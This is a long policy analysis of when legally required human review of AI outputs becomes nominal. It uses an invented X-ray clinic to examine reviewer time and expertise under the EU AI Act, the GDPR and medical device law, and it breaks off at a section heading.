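# When the Required Human Check on AI Is Nominal: Rules, Evidence and Alternative Safeguards Where Staff and Expertise Are Scarce

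## What a human check is and when it is nominal

Many laws and guidelines allow artificial intelligence in serious decisions, such as a diagnosis or a welfare payment, on condition that a person reviews its output. In this human check, a reviewer such as a doctor, nurse or caseworker looks at the output before it takes effect and may accept, change or reject it. Changing or rejecting the output is called an override, which may be right or wrong. A human check is nominal when it exists on paper but nobody could reasonably expect it to catch errors, because the reviewer lacks time, expertise, authority or a practical way to intervene. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the governance of clinical AI, warns that a "nominal human checkpoint" can keep an institution compliant with procedure while leaving the algorithm's influence largely unchanged.

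In an invented example, a clinic's AI system reads 200 chest X-rays a day and gets 5% of them wrong. That is ten wrong readings a day, and nobody knows in advance which ten. The clinic's rules require a clinician to review every reading, but the only clinician available has one spare hour a day.

A clinician who checks 200 AI outputs in an hour has 18 seconds for each, enough to open the image, read the AI's verdict and click. A careful review, in which the clinician studies the image afresh and reads the patient's notes, might take five minutes. At that rate, 200 reviews would take almost 17 hours, which would fill the working days of two people who did nothing else.

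The reviewer could instead spend the hour checking 12 outputs carefully. If the reviewer picks them at random, they will contain 0.6 errors on average, so even a reviewer who never makes a mistake would leave about 9.4 of the day's ten errors in place. The residual error rate, the share of cases still wrong after the check, would fall from 5% to 4.7%. Spending 18 seconds on each output could do better or worse, depending on how many errors are obvious at a glance. In 18 seconds, a reviewer can see that an X-ray is too dark to read, but usually can't spot a faint shadow that the AI missed. A hurried reviewer may also change some correct outputs to wrong ones.

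A real clinic's numbers would differ. To review every output carefully in the hour it has, this clinic would have to cut its volume from 200 outputs a day to 12, and then it would hardly need the AI.

### Approving, supervising and switching off

People use the phrase "human in the loop" for quite different arrangements. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, sort them by what happens if the person does nothing. Where a person must approve every case, the outputs wait, and Baum and Laux call this person a gate. Where a person supervises, the outputs take effect unless the person stops or changes them, which makes the supervisor a switch. The two can look similar. On an older scale of automation that they discuss, one level has the computer act if the human approves, and the next gives the human a limited time to veto. If the clinic's reviewer were ill for a day, 200 patients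 would wait for their results under an approval rule, while under supervision the 200 results would go out unseen.

Supervision also varies in timing. Staff may watch the system as it runs or review its logs at the end of the week, when they can still correct its future behaviour but not the results patients have already received. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* describes a version in which the tool acts first and passes on cases that meet preset criteria for uncertainty, and staff review a selection of its actions shortly afterwards. Only review before an output takes effect is a human check. Human oversight, the term in the EU's AI Act, is broader and covers all the ways people monitor, interpret, overrule or stop a system.

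People can also decide whether the clinic uses the AI system at all, for which patients and within what limits. The European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines call this "human in command". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) applies the idea by asking whether staff can halt the entire system when they suspect a systematic fault, without risk of reprisal. These decisions take far less than 17 hours a day, but they don't correct individual errors, such as an X-ray the AI has already misread.

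Baum and Laux argue that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, but does so without real judgement, is part of the process without overseeing it. They conclude that a well-prepared supervisor who never touches most cases may protect people better, which matters for places with few staff. They argue from definitions rather than data, so they establish that such an arrangement is coherent, but evidence is needed to determine whether it catches more errors.

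### The four conditions

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argued in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* that a clinician's involvement does not by itself amount to meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their four conditions: the clinician must know the system, have time to weigh its output, have the authority to dispute its recommendations, and be able to intervene in practice. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, gives their formal names as epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and intervention effectiveness. Counting only the hours available for review overstates cognitive space, because interruptions reduce what a clinician can do in that time. To address this, the EDPS checklist calls for a maximum workload per shift and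 for reviewers to do no other tasks while they review.

Police and judges in the Basque Country use a risk scale called EPV-R to estimate how likely severe violence by a partner is. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that they often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and that some followed its recommendations without examining them critically. The same document gives social media moderators as an example of reviewers who lack time, since they have seconds to judge the harm in a post that an automated system has flagged.

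Authority means being allowed to reject the AI's output. *Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that retells a Wall Street Journal report, describes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. Beebe received an alert that a patient had sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. She was sure that the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not taken the patient's leukaemia into account, but hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol unless a doctor approved an override.

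Some people still override the AI. Scientific American describes a nurse named Hart, whose charge nurse told him to give a woman intravenous fluids because of an AI sepsis alert. Hart refused because he had noticed her dialysis catheter. Her kidneys were failing to keep up, and the fluid could have ended up in her lungs. He was right to override the alert, but a safeguard is weak if it works only when a nurse disobeys an instruction.

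Clinicians with full authority to overrule an AI can still face burdens for doing so. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a hypothetical specialist who sees a harmless cyst in a patient's thyroid where the AI's output indicates probable cancer. Accepting the output may lead to needless and harmful care, but a specialist who rejects it has to write extra documentation, reassure the patient and, if the AI turns out to be right, face liability for a late diagnosis.

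Practical ability to intervene was weak in Poland's public employment offices, which from 2014 to 2019 used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups with different levels of support. Advisers could formally change the result, but according to the EDPS they had excessive workloads, no clear guidance on when to override, and outputs in a form that made errors hard to see. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Because advisers also lacked time and sometimes authority, the case does not isolate the effect of being unable to intervene in practice. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example, a stop button that does not work. It calls this a "pseudo-option" because the person seems able to influence the system but cannot make a relevant difference.

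### A check badly done and a check that cannot be done

Sterz and colleagues, who come from computer science, law, philosophy and psychology, argue that an effective overseer has causal power (an action that would avert the harm), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and choose that action), self-control and fitting intentions. The first two overlap heavily with the medical list. The last two help to distinguish a check that someone does badly from one that nobody could do.

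Suppose the invented clinic hires two more clinicians and gives them five minutes for each X-ray, but they spend the time on their phones. They are doing the check badly because they have the means but not the intention, and the clinic can respond with training or discipline. Neither would help the original reviewer, who may be as conscientious as anyone but still has only 18 seconds for each X-ray.

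In practice, some of what looks like carelessness belongs with the checks that cannot be done. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS recounts that investigators also faulted Uber's system for doing too little to make sure that the driver stayed attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a fleet of autonomous vehicles that is so dull to watch that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. The overseer then lacks self-control, as they define it, and the oversight fails however good the person's intentions are.

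Some of the four conditions for a medical check are easier to meet than others. A hospital can give nurses authority by changing a rule, and a software supplier can add a working override button. Giving staff enough time means paying wages every day, and knowledge may require a specialist whom the district cannot hire at any salary. Scarcity of staff and expertise therefore mainly limits time and knowledge.

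"Resource-constrained" settings include rural clinics without a specialist and places where clinicians have very large patient loads. In parts of rural Nigeria, for example, an app called Ubenwa has screened newborns for birth asphyxia where no medical expert was available. In such places, more time alone would change little, because a nurse who cannot read a chest X-ray gains almost nothing from having five minutes instead of 18 seconds. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) quotes a *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues on clinicians in poorer countries with very large patient loads. The viewpoint describes oversight that presumes a person is always available as "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" in those settings.

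An office in a rich country is also resource-constrained when it has too many files to review. Between 2016 and 2019 the Australian government ran a debt recovery system called Robodebt, which compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported and often turned discrepancies into debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but the EDPS reports that many processed them without proper review because internal policies and targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS also holds that these employees understood the system well enough to override it and in theory had the power to do so. Unlike staff in the rural clinic, they therefore had the necessary expertise. The pressure came at least partly from targets that management could have changed, but a target that leaves no time for review affects an employee much as a shortage of colleagues does.

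### What kind of error, and why reviewers miss it

The clinic's 5% error rate combines missed cases and false alarms, which two other measures separate. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.

Suppose the 200 X-rays belong to 200 patients, of whom 20 have tuberculosis. If the AI misses four of the 20 and wrongly flags six of the other 180, it makes ten errors, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 97%. If it misses ten of the 20 and raises no false alarms, it also makes ten errors, but its sensitivity is only 50%. Improving one measure tends to worsen the other. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that a system that catches more cancerous skin lesions will typically also flag more harmless ones.

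The distinction matters because the reviewer has only an hour. In the first version, the AI flags 22 patients. Carefully rechecking them all would take just under two hours, which is over budget but not unreasonably so, and could remove the six false alarms. The four missed patients are among the 178 whom the AI cleared, and the reviewer would need almost 15 hours to find them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available information contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues explain that it is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to turn one's attention elsewhere when the machine is nearly always right. A reviewer in the clinic who approves everything without looking is right 19 times out of 20 and may never learn about the one mistake. Experiments have measured the effect in radiologists, among others. It can also affect reviewers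 who have plenty of time, so adding staff would not necessarily remove it.

### Why lawmakers want a person there

Crootof and colleagues, who are legal scholars, complain that policymakers rarely state what they want the human to do. They identify nine possible reasons for requiring a human. Several, such as slowing the process down or preserving jobs, have nothing to do with accuracy.

The most obvious reason for a human check is to catch errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to identify suspected fraud, charge people with it and begin garnishing their wages, all without human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong. Where a human reviewer had taken part, 44% were wrong. Michigan later committed to involving a person in every fraud determination. The comparison favours review, although the two groups of cases may have differed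 in other ways, and a check that leaves 44% of accusations false is still a poor one.

Another reason for a human check is dignity, the idea that someone who faces a serious decision should have a human being deal with their case. Dignity can justify a check even if the reviewer does not make decisions more accurate, but a review that consists of an 18-second click seems less likely to provide it.

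Lawmakers also want someone to be accountable for the result, but the nearest person may take the blame for a bad system. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another vessel in 2017 and ten sailors died, the US Navy charged the captain with homicide. The crew had been using a new, error-prone navigation system that showed which station controlled the steering in type too small for the helmsmen to notice. When the account cited by Crootof and colleagues was written, nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system had faced any known consequences.

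Sterz and colleagues treat a person as morally responsible for reducing a risk only if that person has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. They define an effective overseer as someone who is responsible in this sense and also has fitting intentions. A reviewer who means well but cannot be effective is therefore not morally responsible for the errors that get through. On this account, the clinic's reviewer is not morally responsible for any error that could not be found in 18 seconds, even if the reviewer signed the form. A court might still decide otherwise, and Sterz and colleagues caution against equating their account with legal responsibility.

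## What the EU AI Act and data protection law require

The European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), divides the work of human oversight between the provider, which develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For the invented clinic, the provider is the company that sells the X-ray software, and the deployer is the clinic. The Act binds the clinic only if it is in the EU, so this section assumes it is.

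The oversight duties cover only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. The clinic's X-ray reader almost certainly qualifies as a medical device. Annex III of the Act lists uses that also make a system high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a plain-language overview, mentions exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring. The annex also covers AI that decides who is eligible for public benefits, prices health insurance or sorts emergency patients.

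A deployer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a person's involvement does not change the system's purpose and therefore does not change its classification.

### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the Act's main provision on oversight as it stood on 27 July 2026. Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A provider that sells to small clinics can easily foresee that a reviewer might click through 200 results in an hour, so it arguably has to design the system with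 that in mind.

Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider could design the X-ray software to give no result when an image is too dark to read, or could use the manual to instruct clinicians to compare every result with the image. The provider can write that instruction in one sentence, but following it would take the clinic almost 17 hours a day.

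The fourth paragraph of Article 14 lists what the system must enable the people in charge of oversight to do:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

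The provider must do all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". In the clinic, it might meet that standard with a manual stating that the software misses faint shadows, a warning about over-reliance, a highlighted region on each image, a reject button and an off switch. The reviewer would then have all five abilities but only 18 seconds to use them. The duty on automation bias is particularly light because it concerns only awareness of the tendency, and whether awareness reduces the bias is an empirical question.

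These paragraphs do not require a person to see each output before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, a provider can design for either a supervising switch or an approving gate. So for most systems, the Act requires human oversight but not a human check. Whether a particular deployer needs a human check depends largely on the provider's instructions and on other law.

### Two people for each match

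The fifth paragraph does require a human check for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Suppose each reviewer misses one false match in five. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss a given false match one time in 25. The gain shrinks if the second reviewer knows that the first has approved the match, or if both are looking at the same blurred picture. Separate verification helps with the first problem but does little about the blurred picture.

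The rule also doubles the staff needed for each case, and the Act makes allowances for this. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests that it could be enough for the system to record both verifications automatically in its logs. Those logs would look much the same whether or not the reviewers had checked the match carefully. Article 14 also lifts the requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum wherever EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police and border guards can stop or detain someone because of a match, so the exception may remove the second reviewer in some of the cases where a mistake does the most harm.

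### What the deployer must staff

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The table compares these duties, and the provider's, with the four conditions for a meaningful check that van de Sande and colleagues proposed for medicine.

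| Condition | Provider's duty (Article 14) | Deployer's duty (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Make its limits and its output understandable | Assign people with competence and training |
| Time to weigh the output | None stated | None stated, unless "support" includes time |
| Authority to dispute it | Enable people to disregard or reverse it | Assign people with authority |
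| Practical ability to intervene | Supply a means to override and to stop | Use the system according to the instructions |

The third paragraph of Article 26 adds that deployers remain free to decide how they use their own staff and other resources to carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. An understaffed clinic can therefore decide which clinician carries out the measures and when, but it cannot skip them or treat this freedom as permission to give them only whatever time it can spare.

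### Does the clinic break the law?

Whether an understaffed clinic breaches the AI Act depends on what it is short of and what the provider's manual requires it to do, so a staff shortage alone is not a breach.

If the manual requires a clinician to examine each image afresh before anyone acts on the result, the clinic is breaching its duty to use the system according to the instructions, because it has time to examine only 12 of its 200 images.

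If the clinic instead has no clinician who can read a chest X-ray and gives the reviews to a nurse who has never learned to, that also looks like a breach. The nurse lacks the necessary competence, however much time each review gets. It seems weak to argue that Article 26 requires competence in overseeing the software rather than in radiology when the system's every output is a radiological finding. A nurse could, however, competently supervise a narrower task, such as rejecting blurred images.

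The original case is the difficult one. A qualified clinician has 18 seconds per image, and the manual requires only that a clinician be able to review and override the results. Compliance then depends on how the word "support" is interpreted.

A regulator could argue that "support" in Article 26(2) must add something to competence, training and authority, and that time is the most obvious thing a person with those three might still lack. Under Article 14, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risk. A review that cannot reduce risk does not serve that purpose, and it would be odd if a deployer could meet its duty by paying for one.

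The clinic could answer that the lawmakers set numerical limits where they wanted them. Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months and gives police 48 hours to request authorisation for certain biometric searches, but it sets no figure for a reviewer's workload. It also expressly protects the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A court might hesitate to uphold a fine for exceeding a limit that the clinic could not have looked up.

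The regulator has the better argument at 18 seconds per case, but it would weaken quickly as that time rose. If a clinician had two minutes and said that was usually enough, an authority would probably struggle to prove a breach from the Act's text alone. The Act is therefore stricter about missing expertise than about missing time. As a result, the clinics least able to afford a radiologist have the weakest claim to use the software lawfully.

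The clinic's records could count against it. It must keep the system's automatically generated logs that are under its control. If these logs show when the reviewer opened and approved each result, they would contain about 26,000 approvals after six months of five-day weeks, most of them seconds apart. The clinic must also report serious incidents immediately after identifying them, but it will identify few if its check catches little.

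### Numbers the Act leaves out

The Act sets no minimum time per case and, unlike the EDPS checklist, no maximum workload per shift. It has no rules on breaks or on other duties during a review. It does not require reviewers to catch a minimum share of the system's errors, or anyone to measure how many they catch.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers to declare the system's accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions. The supplier of the clinic's software would have to publish figures like the 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity in the earlier example. Nobody would have to publish the error rate after the clinician's hour of work, which is the figure that matters to patients.

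A technical standard could fill part of this gap. If providers follow a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, their systems are legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reported the publication in October 2026 of the first harmonised standard under the Act, EN 18286:2026, which covers how providers manage quality. The others, including the one on human oversight, were still in development. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the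 standards bodies work. Even a finished standard would mostly govern what providers build, and would be unlikely to specify how many clinicians a clinic must employ.

Guidelines from the Commission are more promising. The draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and Bollard, King and colleagues (2026), in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, noted that guidance on the obligations was to follow. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on the high-risk requirements, and on the duties of providers and deployers, among the Commission's plans for 2026. An amendment passed that July added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, and requires it to pay particular attention to small firms and local public authorities. Those guidelines could explain whether "support" includes time. They would not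 bind a court, but a clinic could at least consult them. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its *Human oversight guideline*, which explains Article 14 on the basis of the original 2024 text.

Some deployers will at least have to describe their oversight in writing. Under Article 27, public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and certain banks and insurers must assess how an Annex III system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment covers human oversight, and the deployer must notify the authorities of the results. The European Commission opened a draft questionnaire for comment from 16 November 2026 to 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). A welfare office might reconsider its staffing if it had to state on an official form that one caseworker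 checks 200 files a day. The clinic would not have to fill in the form for its X-ray reader, because the reader is high-risk as a medical device and not under Annex III.

### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. Articles 14 and 26 will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

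Many systems will be exempt for longer. If a provider put a model of a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to that model, including copies sold later, only after a significant change to its design. The clinic could buy X-ray software in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, provided that the supplier had sold the first copy by July 2028 and had not significantly changed the design since. For systems intended for use by public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design has changed.

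The same regulation lets the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, for products already covered by safety laws that give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where these limits apply. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a clinic's staffing duty would remain even if the provider's design duty were reduced. A separate proposal would exempt medical devices from all of the Act's direct requirements.

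Article 4's duty on staff AI literacy already applies, but it is weaker than it was. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, they need only take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent and trained, but that requirement applies only from later dates.

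### Fines and supervisors

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider that sells a system that does not meet Article 14. For small and medium-sized firms, the ceiling is the lower of the two amounts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, which marks the 2026 changes to the penalty rules. A clinic that takes in €2 million a year would therefore face a maximum fine of €60,000, perhaps less than the yearly cost of one additional clinician. Each country decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies, so a public hospital might face a smaller fine than a private one for the same conduct, or none at all.

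National market surveillance authorities will enforce most of these rules. For a medical device, this will normally be the authority that already oversees such products. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems directly, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 excludes regulated products from that power and leaves most deployers to national authorities. When deciding on a fine, an authority must consider the deployer's size, the harm done, and whether the breach was intentional or negligent. The Act does not specify whether a shortage of staff should count for or against the deployer. An authority would presumably be more sympathetic to a rural clinic that had tried and failed to hire a radiologist than to an agency that had cut its reviewers to save money.

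### Token involvement under data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, already binds deployers. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person has explicitly consented. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Cornelia Kutterer of the Université Grenoble Alpes recommends that organisations planning their oversight under the AI Act take cues from the GDPR.

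Human review has a different legal effect under each law. Under the AI Act, adding a reviewer does not change a system's classification, and human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that classification. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule no longer applies if a reviewer really takes part in the decision, because the decision is not "solely" automated. Deployers therefore have a strong incentive to add a person to the process and call the decision human.

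In their joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in February 2018, Europe's data protection regulators warn that a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If someone routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as solely automated. For a decision to fall outside Article 22, the oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A clinician with 18 seconds has the authority and competence but could not consider all the data.

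The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA (C-634/21), a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at her score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all consumer loan applications. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, nobody would be answerable for the decisive step. They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

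After SCHUFA, the test is how much an output influences decisions in practice, regardless of who formally makes them. That helps against nominal checks, but influence is hard to infer from approval rates. In the clinic, a perfect reviewer would approve the 190 correct results out of 200, while a reviewer who never looked would approve all 200. A court comparing approval rates of 95% and 100% could reasonably say that both reviewers draw strongly on the software.

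In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether people had really made Uber's decisions to deactivate several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. Uber argued that they had, since its procedure required two employees of a risk team to agree before a driver lost access. A lower court had accepted this argument in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human involvement had not been shown to be much more than a purely symbolic act. It reached this finding even though Uber's procedure resembled, on paper, the two-person rule in the AI Act.

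If a court took the same view of the clinic, its results would count as solely automated decisions, at least where they determined whether a patient received further care. Because Article 22 is stricter for health data, the clinic would need suitable safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. If it relied on consent, it would also have to let patients obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the result.

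That could be a more realistic duty for an understaffed clinic than checking everyone. If five patients a day asked for a human review, careful reviews would take 25 minutes, which fits into the clinician's hour. The weakness is that the four patients with undetected tuberculosis have just heard good news and will probably go home without asking, while the six with false alarms have a reason to contest the result. Consent is also not fully free if the only alternative is that nobody reads the X-ray.

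### Effective oversight without a measure

On one reading, Article 14 of the AI Act demands more than Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 concerns human involvement, so a competent clinician who studies every image satisfies it even if they miss the same faint shadows as the software. Under Article 14 the result of the review matters, because people must be able to oversee the system effectively (paragraph 1) and the purpose of that oversight is to prevent or minimise risk (paragraph 2). A diligent review that leaves all ten daily errors in place does not achieve that purpose.

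An arrangement may also satisfy the AI Act but not the GDPR. Suppose the clinic let all 200 results go out unreviewed, had its clinician re-examine a random 12 each day, and switched off the software if errors mounted. Depending on the manual, that might count as effective oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, most of the 200 results would still be solely automated decisions, because no person took part in them. Lawyers who advise a deployer with few staff therefore have to check any arrangement against both laws.

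The objection to relying on Article 14 is that it gives regulators no measure of whether oversight works. In the earlier example, an hour of careful review cut the clinic's error rate from 5% to 4.7%. The clinic can claim that this reduced the risk compared with having no reviewer, but the reduction is close to nothing compared with a fully staffed check that caught most of the errors. The Act does not specify which comparison to make or require the deployer to collect the data for either. Without data, an authority can examine only the manual, the training records and the reject button, all of which a nominal check can have. Michigan's fraud findings were wrong less often when a person had taken part, so *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes too far in its broader objection that there is "no evidence" that oversight works.

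Defenders of the Act can argue that courts could work out what Article 14 requires case by case, as they have with doctors' duty of reasonable care, for which no statute sets a number of minutes. A fixed minimum of, say, three minutes per image would be too long for some images and too short for others. But courts can only do this if people bring cases. The Uber drivers could sue because they knew they had lost their accounts, whereas a patient whose tuberculosis both the software and a hurried clinician have missed may not find out for months, and may never learn that the clinician had 18 seconds.

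## What medical device rules and WHO guidance require

The AI Act's oversight duties do not yet bind the clinic, but medical device law already binds the company that sells its X-ray software. The EU's law is Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR), which took effect in May 2021. It sorts devices into four risk classes, from I (lowest) through IIa and IIb to III (highest). For all but the simplest devices, an independent "notified body" must assess the manufacturer's work before the device goes on sale.

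The MDR does not require a person to review the output of diagnostic software. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which issues final reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist reading them if it finds nothing abnormal. Whether a human check is expected under device law therefore depends on the kind of product the manufacturer chooses to sell.

### The user the manufacturer has in mind

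Every device has an intended purpose, which the manufacturer sets out in the instructions, the sales material and its evaluation of the clinical evidence. The instructions must also name the intended users where that matters, and any special training or qualifications they need. If the clinic's supplier sells its software as an aid for clinicians who can read a chest X-ray, the supplier's evidence has to support that use. The evidence doesn't have to show what happens when a nurse who has never learned to read an X-ray approves the results, because that nurse is not an intended user.

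Under the safety requirements in Annex I of the MDR, the manufacturer must still reduce the risk of use error, consider the training and working environment of the intended users, and assess reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must address risks in a set order, starting with safe design, then adding protective measures such as alarms, and using warnings and training for any risk that remains. An instruction that a clinician must review every result belongs at the bottom of that ranking, well below software that refuses to read an image that is too dark.

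Manufacturers usually test usability under the international standard IEC 62366-1 by watching intended users carry out tasks in simulated conditions. These tests can show whether clinicians find the reject button and understand the highlighted region. They probably won't show what clinicians do late in the afternoon with 150 results left unless the manufacturer simulates that workload, and the MDR does not specify a workload for the test.

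Device law also gives the clinic a reason to keep a nominal check. Under Article 16, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations. If the clinic announced that it would send out all 200 results unread, a regulator could argue that it had turned an aid for clinicians into a standalone product. If a clinician clicks on each result after 18 seconds, the intended purpose is unchanged on paper, which makes the clinic's legal position safer without making patients much safer.

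### Follow-up after the sale

The manufacturer must collect and analyse data on the software's performance for as long as it is in use. For devices in class IIa and above, the manufacturer must summarise the findings in a periodic safety update report. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, and an incident can include a use error that results from the device's design.

This could reveal problems that no single clinic would notice. A supplier with a hundred customers might find that its software misses faint shadows on images from one make of X-ray machine. But someone must first discover that a result was wrong. When the software misses a case of tuberculosis and the hurried clinician approves the result, the log records agreement. Ten errors a day make 2,600 in a year of five-day weeks, and the supplier might hear about only the few patients who come back sicker. It would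 learn much more if the clinic carefully re-read randomly chosen images and sent it the results, but the MDR does not require the clinic to do so.

### The proposal to take medical AI out of Article 14

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the MDR and the parallel law on laboratory tests. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), COM(2025) 1023, is mostly about making certification cheaper and more predictable, with estimated savings of more than €3 billion a year. One short amendment near the end would move both device laws from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act.

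High-risk AI in Section A products must meet the AI Act's requirements directly. For Section B products, such as cars and aircraft, most of the Act does not apply and each sector's own legislation sets the requirements. If medical devices moved to Section B, medical AI would still be labelled "high-risk", but Article 14 would not bind the supplier and Article 26 would not bind the clinic. Neither article applies to devices until August 2028, so if the move took effect before then, they might never apply to medical AI.

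The proposal offers a partial substitute. A new Article 5(7) of the MDR would let the Commission change the safety requirements for devices through delegated acts, which are secondary rules that the Commission adopts and Parliament or the Council can block. Under Article 5(8), the Commission "shall take into account" the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2, of the AI Act when it writes rules for high-risk AI devices. That section includes Article 14 but not Article 26, so the Commission would not have to consider the deployer's duty to provide competent, trained and supported reviewers. Article 5(8) also sets no deadline for the Commission to write any rules.

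No EU device rule would then cover the person who reviews the clinic's X-rays. The GDPR's rule against token involvement would still apply. National law could fill some of the gap. In Germany, for example, an ordinance allows only people with the necessary training, or knowledge and experience, to use a medical device. Like Article 26, the ordinance is stricter about a lack of expertise than about a lack of time.

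The same proposal would loosen the outside checks on the software itself:

- Some software would move to a lower risk class. Software that fell to class I would normally need no notified body, and would therefore stop being high-risk under the AI Act as well.
- For devices in classes IIa and IIb, notified bodies would examine the technical documents of one representative device, which could stand for a whole category or even a manufacturer's entire portfolio.
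- Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious deterioration of health or threat to public health.
- According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, safety update reports for classes IIb and III would be due every two years instead of every year, and those for class IIa only when necessary.

If the clinic's software is in class IIb, it could make 5,200 errors between reports. That might be acceptable if someone checked the results carefully, but the proposal would also remove the duty to provide such a person. The Commission prepared no impact assessment, which it considered neither necessary nor appropriate because the amendments do not change the law's objectives.

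### Duplication or a gap

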